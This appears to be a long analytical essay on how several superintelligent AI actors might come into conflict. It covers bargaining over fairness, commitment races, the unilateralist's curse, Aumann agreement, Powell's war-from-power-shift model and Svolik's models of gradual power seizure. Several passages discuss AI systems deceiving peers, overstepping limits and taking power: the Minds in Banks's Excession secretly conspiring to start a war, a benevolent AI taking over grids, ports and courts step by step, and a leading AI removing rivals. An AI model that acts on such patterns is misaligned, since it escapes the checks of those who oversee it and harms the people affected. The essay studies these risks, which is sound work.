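| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Equal halves | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.707 |

If A asks for its share under the Nash rule and B asks for its share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, their demands add up to 1.05 times what is available, so both cannot be met. Neither is greedy, since each would accept the rule it uses if their positions were reversed. If A follows the utilitarian rule and B insists on an equal split, the demands add up to 1.25 times what is available.

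More intelligence would not obviously settle which rule is right, because each has a property the other lacks. Suppose the constitution of the shared world bars A from holding more than 70% of it. The Nash rule still gives A two-thirds, because the limit removes only divisions the rule would not have chosen. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A's share drops to just under half, because the limit lowers the most A could hope for. A might reasonably complain that it has lost a fifth of its share because of a limit it was never going to reach.

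B could answer with another case. Suppose the actors can each have 0.75 of their ideal, or one can have everything and the other nothing. Both rules choose 0.75 each. Then a discovery allows A to have its whole ideal while B still gets 0.7. The Nash rule now gives A 1 and lowers B to 0.7, although the discovery took no option away from B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses a lottery that gives each an expected 0.77, so both gain.

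Actors who cared only about the outcome would seldom fight over the gap between the two rules. A can settle for 0.618 or hold out for 0.667. If both get nothing when both hold out, A should hold out only if it is at least 93% sure that B will give way, and B faces a similar threshold. A fight is more likely if each actor treats its preferred rule as a matter of principle, or if their makers built the rules into them.

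Both rules also measure each side's gains relative to what it would get if talks failed, so an actor gets a larger share if it can make failure worse for the other side. If A could threaten to do something after a breakdown that B would value at −0.5, the Nash rule would raise A's share from 0.67 to 0.81. A division can therefore meet a respected standard of fairness and still reflect blackmail. To avoid this, well-intentioned actors would have to agree on a baseline that excludes such threats, and they may disagree about what counts as a threat.

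### When trained agents follow different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tests what happens when AI agents that have learned to cooperate have different ideas of fairness. The researchers had in mind companies that train negotiating systems separately and release them without first agreeing on how the systems should choose between deals. They use "normative disagreement" to mean that the agents were trained with inconsistent standards for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes.

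Their simplest bargaining game has two players who each choose B or S and get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. B gives the highest total, S gives the most equal result, and tossing a coin between them gives the highest Nash product. In a symmetrical game, where the players could swap places without changing anything, every impartial rule would recommend the coin toss.

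The researchers used a repeated version of this game and a more complicated one in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. They compared these with the repeated prisoner's dilemma and another coin game, which each have only one obvious way to cooperate. They trained agents with two methods: one that took account of how the other agent would learn, and one that taught agents to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and to punish partners who departed from it. They then tested each agent with its training partner and with partners from separate training runs.

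When there was only one way to cooperate, agents from separate runs usually still cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with partners from other runs who had the same standard of fairness, and much worse with those who had a different one. In the more complicated bargaining game, the two agents could take some coins only by acting together, and doing so benefited one of them more. A partner concerned with equality sometimes took a coin for itself to even things up, and agents trained on total welfare punished some of these moves as cheating. Superintelligent powers that sustain cooperation by punishing cheaters might likewise punish partners who thought they were being fair.

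Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive agents, which can follow more than one standard. The agent first checks whether its partner is following a different acceptable standard. If so, it chooses again from its own list of acceptable standards. It punishes only behavior that no acceptable standard would explain. Cooperation improved considerably even when only one of the two agents was adaptive. In the simpler bargaining game, coordination failed only when the agents' lists had no standard in common.

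Agents that accept more than one standard of fairness avoid conflict but can be exploited, and the researchers regard this trade-off as fundamental. For example, an agent that would accept either total welfare or equality as the standard ends up following the equal rule every time it meets one that accepts only equality. The agents in these experiments also knew each other's payoffs exactly, whereas real negotiators have reasons to hide theirs. The experiments show that separately trained cooperators can fail in simple games, but not how often much more capable agents would.

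### Races to commit

If stubborn agents do better against flexible ones, each side has a reason to become stubborn first. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo called the resulting danger a commitment race. If an actor irrevocably commits to a demand and lets its rival know, the rival must either accept what is left or get nothing. Both actors may therefore rush to commit, and end up with demands that cannot both be met.

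Suppose two selfish actors can each stay flexible or bind themselves to demanding 80% of the world. If both stay flexible, they split it equally. If only one is bound, it gets 80% and the other gets 20%. If both are bound, they clash and neither gets anything. When they choose at the same time, in one equilibrium each binds itself with probability 0.6, so they clash 36% of the time. Value overlap (*v*) makes clashes much rarer. When *v* is 0.5, each binds itself with probability 0.2 and they clash 4% of the time. When *v* is 0.9, they clash about 0.1% of the time.

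Intelligence may not help much in a race to commit first, because it rewards actors for committing before they think. An actor that studies its rival and finds it already committed will want to give way. It might have done better to commit without looking, if its rival could have predicted this and adjusted. Two very capable actors could therefore make their most important decisions early, when they know least. A well-intentioned actor might not see its early commitment as aggressive, since it could believe it was committing only to what was fair.

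One reply is for each actor to commit to its demand on the condition that, if the demands conflict, each gives up half of the excess. In the earlier example, A would get 0.642 and B 0.358. This prevents the collision but encourages both to inflate their demands beforehand, unless they can show that the demands come from a principle they would apply to themselves.

Yudkowsky suggested another policy in 2013, before Kokotajlo named the problem. An actor facing a demand it considers unfair should concede something, but slightly too little to make the demand profitable. One way to do this is to accept at random with a set probability. Suppose B thinks that A's fair share is 0.618 and A demands 0.667. If B accepts with a probability of 92% and otherwise refuses, A can expect 0.613, slightly less than the 0.618 it would get by asking for what B considers fair. If A demands 0.9, B accepts with a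 probability of at most 68%, and A again gains nothing by asking for more.

A major advantage of this policy is that B need not know whether A is sincere. An honest disagreement about fairness creates a small risk of failure, while attempted extortion creates a larger one and gains A nothing. But the policy works only if A learns of it before binding itself. Small risks also add up. If each dispute has an 8% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in ten disputes is 57%. The policy is therefore best for disputes where failure means a lost opportunity, and a poor choice where failure means war. Stastny and colleagues suggest a different approach for future work: training agents to discuss which principles of fairness to use.

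### Two novels about benevolent machines

In John C. Wright's *The Golden Age* (2002), superintelligent machines called Sophotechs help run a rich, peaceful civilisation spanning the solar system. They are said to agree on morality because they think any mind that is intelligent enough and honest with itself will derive the same morality from logic. Their disagreements do not become power struggles. The conflict comes from people, who shun the hero, Phaethon, while the machines decline to overrule them. In the sequels, the Sophotechs meet a hostile machine whose makers prevented it from examining its own motives.

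Wright assumes the convergence that MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt, and adds that only a defect in a mind could prevent it. A reader who accepts that minds will converge has little reason to fear several superintelligences. But the claim about defects could be dangerous if it is false, because each side in a sincere disagreement would have reason to think the other was defective.

In Greg Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998), set in Asimov's universe, robots with the same original laws and the same wish to protect people become enemies because they disagree about one further law. The robot Daneel Olivaw follows this Zeroth Law, which places the protection of humanity above the protection of any individual, and has secretly guided human history for thousands of years. Another group of robots, the Calvinians, rejects the law and works against him. In Asimov's own fiction, by contrast, Susan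 Calvin attributes a similar law to the four Machines, all of which accept it.

The First Law's ban on letting people come to harm makes this dispute especially hard to settle. If Daneel sacrifices a few people for the sake of humanity, a Calvinian cannot stand aside without breaking that law. Dividing the galaxy between them would not help, and neither would offering the Calvinians good works elsewhere in return for their tolerance. Moral trade requires actors to tolerate some things they think wrong in exchange for others they think right, and Bear's robots are built to be incapable of such tolerance.

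## Unilateral action by a well-meaning member

Bear's robots fight because some accept a law that the others reject. Actors with identical values could still come into conflict over a question of fact, such as whether a risky act would do more good than harm. If each is free to act on its own judgement, the one that judges the act most favourably decides for everybody.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, and temperatures fall for everyone. When any one member of a group can act alone, action tends to be taken too often, and Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even if all twenty nations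 care only about the common good and none is biased in favour of acting.

### How errors add up

Suppose an act would be harmful, and each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one, independently of the others. Each refrains with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

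If nine actors each have an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, and any of them can take it alone, there is a 37% chance that at least one will.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the chance *p* that an actor goes ahead with a harmful act depends on how harmful the act is. Each actor's estimate of the act's value is the true value plus a random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), *p* is about 16%, and there is an even chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead. If the harm is three times as large, *p* is about 0.1%, and the chance that at least one of nine actors goes ahead is only about 1%. The curse should therefore cause many mildly bad acts and few disastrous ones, as long as actors judge disasters as accurately as they judge everything else. *Response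 to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives a reason to doubt that they would. Extreme disasters are so rare that estimates of them rest more on theoretical models than on data, and different actors' models can give very different answers.

Small risks also build up over time. Suppose nine actors face one tempting but harmful option a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one of them takes such an option within a century is about 59%. If the option is to seize power for everyone's good, a single mistake can end the power-sharing arrangement.

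### Votes and vetoes

If the nine actors decide by majority vote, a harmful act goes ahead only when at least five of them misjudge it. If each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging it, that happens about once in 30,000 such decisions.

The opposite problem arises when any member can veto a beneficial act. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse myth of Baldr. The goddess of the underworld agreed to release him if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed dead. If each of nine actors has a 5% chance of mistaking a good act for a bad one, at least one of them vetoes it 37% of the time. The table compares these rules with two others.

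| Supporters needed, out of nine | A harmful act goes ahead | A beneficial act fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | Almost never |
| Two | 7% | Almost never |
| Three | 0.8% | Almost never |
| Five (a majority) | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Nine (any member can veto) | Almost never | 37% |

Even a rule that nobody may act without one supporter removes most of the danger.

When the same question comes up repeatedly, vetoes are less likely than unilateral action to lead to the wrong outcome, although the two look equally bad in the table. If each actor judges afresh every time, vetoes have about a 5% chance of blocking a good proposal three times in a row, while the chance that somebody carries out a harmful one on at least one of three occasions is 75%. A veto is therefore the safer rule for acts that nobody can undo, unless delay is itself dangerous, but it loses this advantage if the actors never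 change their minds.

### Errors that minds share

Voting protects this well only if the voters err independently. Superintelligences that are copies of one another, or that learned from the same data, would often make the same mistakes. Suppose that all nine actors reach the same judgment on some questions and judge independently on the rest, and that each still errs 5% of the time.

| Questions on which all nine think alike | Harmful act if anyone may act | Harmful act under majority vote |
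|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 31% | 1% |
| 50% | 21% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Similar minds suffer less from the unilateralist's curse, because it arises only when someone disagrees with the rest. But voting also prevents far fewer of their errors. If they think alike on a fifth of questions, a majority errs about 300 times as often as a majority of independent voters would.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives an illustration in which a company runs five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one AI model. Criminals find a pattern of wording that this model misreads, and all five agents miss the fraud. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.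 Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The 60% figure doesn't show how well a vote on whether to act would work, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. We would need to know how often the models are wrong together.

### Whether talking produces agreement

Bostrom and colleagues' first remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can work better than a vote because it takes account of how good or bad each actor thinks the act is. In their model, averaging the estimates of nine actors who would each err 5% of the time reduces the error rate to about one in 2.5 million decisions.

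But the actors may not know who else is in a position to act, or may have no time to consult. Sharing information can itself be dangerous, as when a scientist discovers how to make a deadlier virus. And people often still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

Perfectly rational actors might not disagree. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors (the probabilities they would assign before learning anything), and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

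The proof starts from the smallest set of possible situations that A and B both know, as common knowledge, to contain the truth. A's information divides this set into parts, and A's estimate must be the same number, *q*<sub>A</sub>, in every part, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event over the whole set is therefore *q*<sub>A</sub>. By the same reasoning, it is also B's estimate, *q*<sub>B</sub>, so the two estimates are equal.

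Two members can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In a version of Aumann's example, there are four equally likely situations, and a plan is safe in the first and fourth but harmful in the second and third. A can tell only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. B can tell only whether it is the fourth. If it is the first, A thinks the plan has a 1/2 chance of being safe and B thinks it has a 1/3 chance. Each can work out the other's estimate, but B can't be sure that A knows B's, because B can't rule out the third situation. In that situation, A would have to allow for the fourth, where B would be certain that the plan was safe.

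Now B says "one third" aloud, which rules out the fourth situation. If the third situation were the real one, A would realise this and put the chance of safety at zero. Instead A repeats "one half". B concludes from this that the real situation is the first or the second, and revises its own estimate to one half. They now agree, though neither knows that the plan is safe.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain the result by saying that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. But the listener has to believe that the opinion is honest and well reasoned. Aumann observed that people who respect one another's judgement still disagree heartily, and suggested that they may suspect each other of systematic bias.

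Superintelligent actors with the same values would have little reason to lie and might reason almost perfectly, but they could still have different priors. Aumann cites John Harsanyi's argument that rational people should differ in their probabilities only because they have different information, but this might not hold for separately built minds. Suppose A starts out giving a plan a 50% chance of being good, while B gives it 10%. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if the plan is good. A now gives the plan a 75% chance and B gives it 25%, and they have no more evidence to exchange. If the evidence had instead been a hundred times as likely, they would have reached 99% and 92%. Actors should therefore agree about familiar matters, where they have plenty of evidence, but may still disagree about something that has never happened before.

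Copies of one mind would start with the same priors and could pool what they learned very efficiently. But they would also share any errors in those priors, and discussion would not reveal them.

Discussion can even make a group's judgement worse if its members share their conclusions but not their evidence. Suppose nine actors vote openly, one after another, on an act that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each one's private evidence is right 95% of the time. If the first two vote the same way, the third should follow them whatever its own evidence suggests, and so should everyone after it. The majority is then wrong about 0.3% of the time, more than eighty times as often as in a secret ballot. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), which tests language models on reasoning problems, warns of similar herding. Making models more stubborn has a drawback too, according to *Conformity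 Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), because a model that resists its peers when they are wrong also tends to resist them when they are right.

### Acting less, or letting others decide

An actor can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, so it should estimate the act's value assuming that all the others have considered it and declined. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually whoever overestimated its value most.

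Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious actors should be when the true values of possible acts and the actors' errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. If two actors could act, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. Each of the four would then approve only about a quarter of the options it considered, instead of the half that a lone actor would approve.

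They doubt that people could manage such calculations in practice. A superintelligence might find them easy but still get the wrong answer if it overrated its own accuracy. It would also have to know how many others had considered the act, because inaction by those who had never thought of it would not be evidence against it.

Another approach is for each member to follow the group's decision even when it disagrees. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought." The simplest version gives the decision to one member, such as the tallest or one drawn by lot. With the figures used above, this reduces the chance of a harmful act from 37% to 5%. But it doesn't protect against that member's mistakes, and the others may refuse to accept its decision.

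The actors could instead follow existing laws and customs. At the highest level there may be none, in which case the actors can create their own procedure. In 1974, for example, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines.

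Majority voting is more accurate than relying on one member, but the actors have to decide who votes. If only those able to carry out the act can vote, the vote excludes the people it would affect and anyone who thought the act so bad that they never developed the means. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a nation that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They suggest that the others might fairly exclude it, which would give nations a reason to accept the outcome. Exclusion would not stop a determined nation, and the threat of later punishment might not either if the nation was sure it was saving the world.

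When communication is impossible, an actor can imagine how the group would vote and act only if it expects a majority to approve. This works less well if the actor overestimates how many others share its view, but Bostrom and colleagues expect it to weaken the unilateralist's curse somewhat even then.

Long periods of deference could also weaken the judgement that a group relies on. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) points out that a group needs independent judgement only occasionally, when circumstances change and its routines fail, but has to maintain it all the time. If dissenters look like opponents, others may stop cooperating with them, which leaves members little reason to keep thinking for themselves. After centuries of peaceful agreement, a group of superintelligences could have no member able to notice a serious mistake.

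### The case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues concede that deferring to the group might not have served humanity well in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought that leaking them would do no good, so Ellsberg would not have leaked them if he had imagined a vote among those colleagues and followed the result. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession in support of acting alone.

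But people may remember the successes better than the failures. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, brought a few European rabbits to Australia, supposing they could do little harm, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues add that people in the past may have been far too deferential for other reasons, in which case the curse could have brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. They suspect this matters less in modern science, which rewards originality.

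How much a lone dissenter should trust its own judgement depends on how independent the others are. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and one actor favours it while eight oppose it. If all nine are right 95% of the time and err independently, the chance that the dissenter is right is about one in 900 million. If the other eight are copies that always think alike, they count as one opinion, and the chance is one half. Ellsberg's colleagues worked within the same institutions, so their judgements were probably far from independent, and a society of near-identical minds would need dissenters for a similar reason.

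Armstrong argues that the unilateralist's curse matters most where nothing else would catch a mistake. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing despite signs of possible side effects, because later tests are meant to find them. By contrast, the governments of the 1920s were poorly equipped to regulate pollution, so the inventor of leaded petrol should have been much more careful. He thinks caution matters most with extreme risks, weak regulation and new technologies. Superintelligent actors could face all three at once, with no higher authority to correct them.

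### Iain M. Banks's "Excession"

Banks's novel *Excession* (1996) shows what can happen when benevolent superintelligences act in secret from one another. It is set in the Culture, a rich galactic society of humanoids and machines. The most powerful machines, the Minds, run its ships and artificial worlds and have no formal government. According to The Culture Wiki's *Mind Incident Group*, one Mind usually responds to an emergency by starting a secret discussion with others that think like it, and they bring in more members as the crisis grows. The members can eject one another by consensus, and in the novel they remove their first coordinator for being boring.

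The emergency is the arrival of the Excession, a black sphere that nobody understands and that seems to be older than the universe. The Interesting Times Gang, an informal and highly respected group of Minds, coordinates the response. Some of its members are more concerned about the Affront, a neighbouring species that delights in cruelty. The Culture has tried to improve the Affront's behaviour with bribes and gifts of technology, and it has not wanted another great war since its last one, but these members conspire to start one. According to TV Tropes' *Excession*, a fan-written guide, they manipulate some of the Affront into attacking the Culture, which gives the Culture an excuse to intervene. The Affront seize a store of unused Culture warships and try to claim the Excession.

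Only the conspirators know the whole plan. The Affront believe they are outwitting the Culture and realise only gradually that they've, as Kirkus Reviews puts it, "been suckered into" a war they can't win. Other Minds suspect a conspiracy but don't know its purpose. Hardly anyone suspects that the *Sleeper Service*, a supposedly eccentric ship, has secretly built more than 80,000 warships.

No rule makes the conspirators ask their peers for permission, and their secrecy leaves the others with nothing definite to oppose. Discovery, guilt and superior force stop them. A warship called the *Killing Time* identifies one of them, the *Attitude Adjuster*, and demands the names of the rest. The Culture Wiki's entry "Killing Time" recounts how the warship then makes the *Attitude Adjuster* face its responsibility for an enormous crime, and the *Attitude Adjuster* kills itself. The war soon ends,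 after the *Sleeper Service* reveals its fleet and the Excession vanishes.

The affair leads the Minds to suspect and investigate one another. One of them likens its peers, rushing to possess the Excession, to kings fighting over gold and rubies. The Culture apparently punishes the conspirators but otherwise carries on much as before. According to The Culture Wiki, it also starts taking more direct steps to limit the Affront's expansion and behaviour. The conspirators therefore get part of what they wanted, which might encourage others to try something similar. Because the plot began inside one of the Culture's most respected groups, a good reputation would no longer be enough reason to trust such a committee.

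Much of this follows from the theory. Any Mind may act without permission, so the few that most favour war can start one. Needing accomplices does little to stop them, because they can look for Minds that already agree. If five Minds are enough to carry out the plot, and each of 1,000 independently has a 1% chance of favouring it, there is about a 97% chance that at least five will. Secrecy also rules out Bostrom and colleagues' main remedies, because the conspirators can't pool evidence with Minds they are deceiving or put the plan to a vote.

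Other features are there because Banks needed them for his plot. The Excession appears at a convenient time, a hidden fleet is ready when the Culture needs it, and one conspirator has a conscience strong enough to destroy it. The theory doesn't make any of these likely. Banks also makes the Affront so vile that the conspirators may have judged the facts correctly, including the harm a war would do, and still thought it worth deceiving their peers to end the cruelty. In that case they differed from the other Minds in their values, and sharing more evidence would not have stopped them.

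## Shifts in relative power

The *Sleeper Service* could help end the war in *Excession* because hardly anyone knew about its fleet. A shift in power that everyone can foresee may be just as dangerous as a hidden one, because the side that expects to lose power has a reason to fight before it weakens.

### Why a rising power cannot reassure its rival

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains when such a war happens. Two actors divide a stream of benefits, one period at a time. Either can go to war to secure an expected share of all the remaining benefits, but war destroys some of them, and nobody can enforce promises about later divisions. An actor whose power is about to grow can therefore offer its rival at most everything there is to divide now, plus a promise of whatever it will still be willing to give up once it is strong. If that offer is worth less than what the rival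 can expect to secure by fighting today, the rival fights.

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of eleven periods, starting now, and value all the periods equally. A war destroys 10% of the prize for good, and the winner takes the rest. B has a 0.5 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.2 chance from the next period on. War now is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 11 = 4.95 to B. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole prize in this period. After that, A only has to give B what B could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 a period. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 10 × 0.18 = 2.8 to B, so B attacks.

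Both could have done better. If B could count on 45% of the prize in every period, it would have no reason to fight, and A would get 6.05 instead of the 4.95 it expects from war. A would gladly promise this, but B knows that from the next period A could get 82% by threatening war, so it can't rely on the promise.

The 2.8 figure assumes that A dictates terms once it is strong. Powell's own test is more favorable to peace, because it assumes the weaker side gets the best later terms the stronger side would accept. A would settle for 0.72 a period, leaving B 0.28, so peace would be worth 3.8 to B, which is still too little.

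Value overlap changes the result. If B values a world run by A at *v*, war now is worth 4.95 + 4.95*v* to it, because A wins half the time. Once *v* is above about 0.64, a weakened B would sooner yield everything than fight, so A can take everything, and peace is worth 1 + 10*v*. The two are equal when *v* is about 0.78, and above that B prefers peace. The threshold depends on how many periods follow the shift:

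| Periods to follow | War now, for a selfish B | Peace, for a selfish B | B prefers peace if *v* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.70 | 1.90 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 2.80 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 45.45 | 19.00 | 0.81 |

A longer future makes the problem worse because A can never hand over more than one period's prize in advance, while B's later losses keep growing. The threshold levels off at about 0.82, so enough goodwill prevents the war however long the future is. If B could also rely on A to show restraint and give it the best later terms A would accept, the threshold with ten periods to follow would be only about 0.35. But *v* is B's estimate of what A will do once it is far more powerful, and B has never seen A in that position.

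### How large and how sudden

Under Powell's test, when the actors are very patient, the declining side fights if the drop in its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives a war, is larger than the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys 10%, a drop of more than about 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half, even a drop from certain victory to certain defeat is not enough.

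The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size, because the test applies to how much power shifts between one bargain and the next. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 fails the test if it happens in one step, but passes if it happens in three equal steps with a new bargain after each. Superintelligent actors could renegotiate very often, which should help, although their relative power might also change very quickly.

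Knowing more about each other would not help. Powell objects to explanations of war that rely on hidden information because they imply that a state would always rather satisfy a rival than fight it if it knew what the rival wanted. As Britain learned what Hitler wanted in the 1930s, it became surer that it would refuse. Days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east. Fearon observed that after a few years of civil war both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve well, yet many such wars continue. Even if two superintelligences could read each other's plans perfectly, they might learn only that they were going to fight.

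Some concessions themselves shift power. The Golan Heights were both a prize and a military position, and computers would be both a prize and a weapon for superintelligent actors. Fearon showed that such concessions need not lead to war if each shifts power only a little, even though each leads to further demands. The stronger side makes one demand after another, each the most the other will accept without fighting. Fighting starts when a single concession causes a jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. With a war that destroys 10%, Powell calculates that only a jump of about 11 points or more would make war certain. A world divided like this could stay peaceful until one actor had nearly everything.

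Powell's mechanism can also work inside an actor that has rival factions. Suppose a state holds half of a disputed prize, and whichever faction governs it takes 80% of what the state has. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of keeping office in peacetime, but a 90% chance after a victory. The state would win a war with probability 0.5 and, as before, the fighting would destroy 10% of the prize. The state expects 0.5 from peace and 0.45 from war, but the ruling faction expects 0.25 from peace and 0.33 from war, so it chooses war. An organisation whose leaders use superintelligent AI to hold on to office could do the same, even if it wished its neighbours well.

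### What could shift the balance

Self-improvement is the most obvious source of shifts, but whether it widens a lead depends on how hard each further improvement is. Suppose an actor's capability *x* grows at a rate of *x*^*k*. If *k* is 1, every actor grows by the same percentage in the same time, so an actor that is twice as capable as its rival remains twice as capable.

When *k* is above 1, the more capable actor grows by a larger percentage, so its relative lead widens. With *k* = 2, suppose A starts at 1 and B at 0.9. A is about twice as capable as B by the time A has grown tenfold, and about twelve times as capable by the time A has grown a hundredfold. When *k* is below 1, improvements get harder faster than the improver gets better at finding them, so the relative lead shrinks. With *k* = 0.5, an actor that starts with four times its rival's capability has only about 1.4 times as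 much by the time it has grown twelvefold.

Actors may also grow at different rates because one has a better design. If A and B start with equal capability, and A doubles its capability every ten months and B every twelve, A will be twice as capable as B after five years and sixteen times as capable after twenty.

A leader could pull further ahead because it can use its research skill to become better at research, and because it can keep its discoveries secret. A laggard could catch up because copying is usually easier than inventing. It can see which approaches worked, buy what it lacks from third parties, and make easy improvements that the leader has already exhausted. Physical limits on speed and energy should also slow the leader first. The lead could therefore grow early on and shrink near those limits, but the leader could remove a rival before it had a chance to catch up.

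Even a possible runaway can cause a war. In the running example, suppose B thinks its chance of winning may fall to 0.2 or may stay at 0.5. If A can hold B to its war value either way, a selfish B attacks once it puts the probability of the fall above about 20%. At a *v* of 0.7, the threshold is about 36%. Uncertainty about self-improvement could therefore start a war that neither side would have fought if it had known the future.

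Computing power raises a similar problem. With more computers, an actor can run more copies of itself, think faster, or try more experiments, and can then use what it learns to build still more computers. An actor that controls the chip factories or the energy supply could also slow its rivals by withholding chips or energy. Equal shares of the world's hardware would not guarantee equal power, because one actor might discover a program that does the same work with a tenth of the computing, and an agreement that counted only machines would miss that advantage.

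Expansion into space could upset the balance more slowly. If two actors send out probes at the same speed in different directions, the volume each reaches grows with the cube of the time since launch. A ten-year head start gives the first actor eight times its rival's volume after twenty years, but only about 3% more after a thousand. If one actor's probes are 10% faster, it keeps a lasting advantage of about a third in volume. A head start matters much more if the first to arrive can keep everyone else out.

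Distance also makes it harder to see what others are building. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so an inspector on Earth would learn of a build-up there at least four years late. But most of space is still unclaimed. If the actors divided it before anyone set out, and put observers from every party on every expedition, each could grow without taking anything from the others.

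### Taking power a little at a time

A member of the arrangement may itself shift the balance of power by deliberately taking more than its share, in steps so small that no single one seems worth a war. Suppose A holds half of the world and everyone else holds the other half. A wins any war with a probability equal to its share, and war destroys 10% of everything. Fighting would leave the others with an expected 45% of the present world, so they would rather lose up to 5% of it than fight. Each step leaves them weaker, and the same reasoning applies to the next. If each step takes a tenth of what they have left, they hold about 17% of the world after ten steps and less than 5% after twenty-two.

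Goodwill makes this easier. When *v* is 0.5, the others would let A take up to 15% of the world in its first step instead of 5%, and when *v* is 0.8, they would let it take up to 45%. If A is benevolent, it might not think of itself as seizing anything. It might take over the power grid because it runs grids best, then the ports, then the courts, with good results each time.

Milan Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) explains how a dictator can take more power than he and his allies agreed he would have. If the allies could see every step and look ahead, they would set a limit early and fight when he crossed it. But they see only imperfect signs of what he is doing. They can rebel, but a rebellion may fail, and an innocent ruler may produce the same signs as a guilty one, so they let small suspicions pass. Each unpunished step makes the dictator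 stronger and the next rebellion less likely to succeed.

Svolik distinguishes contested dictatorships, in which the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten to remove him, from established ones, in which he has gained so much power that they no longer can. A long record of calm can be a sign that power-sharing has broken down, because the risk of open revolt falls once the ruler is established and no longer really shares power.

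*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) looks more closely at the threat of rebellion. Each ally can back the ruler or join a challenger, and a rebellion succeeds only if more than a fraction *ρ* of the allies join. An ally who backs a surviving ruler gets *b*, while one who joins a failed rebellion suffers a penalty *r*. The allies have slightly different impressions of what the challenger would give them. The model implies that an ally rebels when the challenger's offer seems to exceed *ρ*(*b* + *r*).

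Suppose *b* and *r* are both 1 when the ruler keeps his promises. If half of the allies are enough to overthrow him, a challenger has to offer more than 1. If the ruler keeps everything for himself, *b* drops to 0 and the challenger only has to offer more than 0.5, so cheating makes him much easier to overthrow. Suppose instead that overthrowing him takes 90% of the allies. Even if he gives them nothing, a challenger has to offer more than 0.9, so he is almost as safe as a ruler who keeps his promises but can be overthrown by half of his allies.

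A larger group of allies may also resist less, since each can leave the risk to somebody else. For example, suppose any one ally can stop a seizure by giving up 0.2, and every ally gains 1 if it is stopped. In the equilibrium where all allies use the same strategy, the chance that nobody acts is 4% with two allies and about 17% with ten. Goodwill towards the other allies should reduce that chance, but goodwill towards the one seizing power would not.

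### What the history of dictators suggests

Svolik's data show that dictators and their allies can't rely much on rules. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) reports his finding that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence. These figures fit Svolik's assumption that no authority stands above the ruler and his allies, but they don't show how gradually the rulers had gathered power beforehand.

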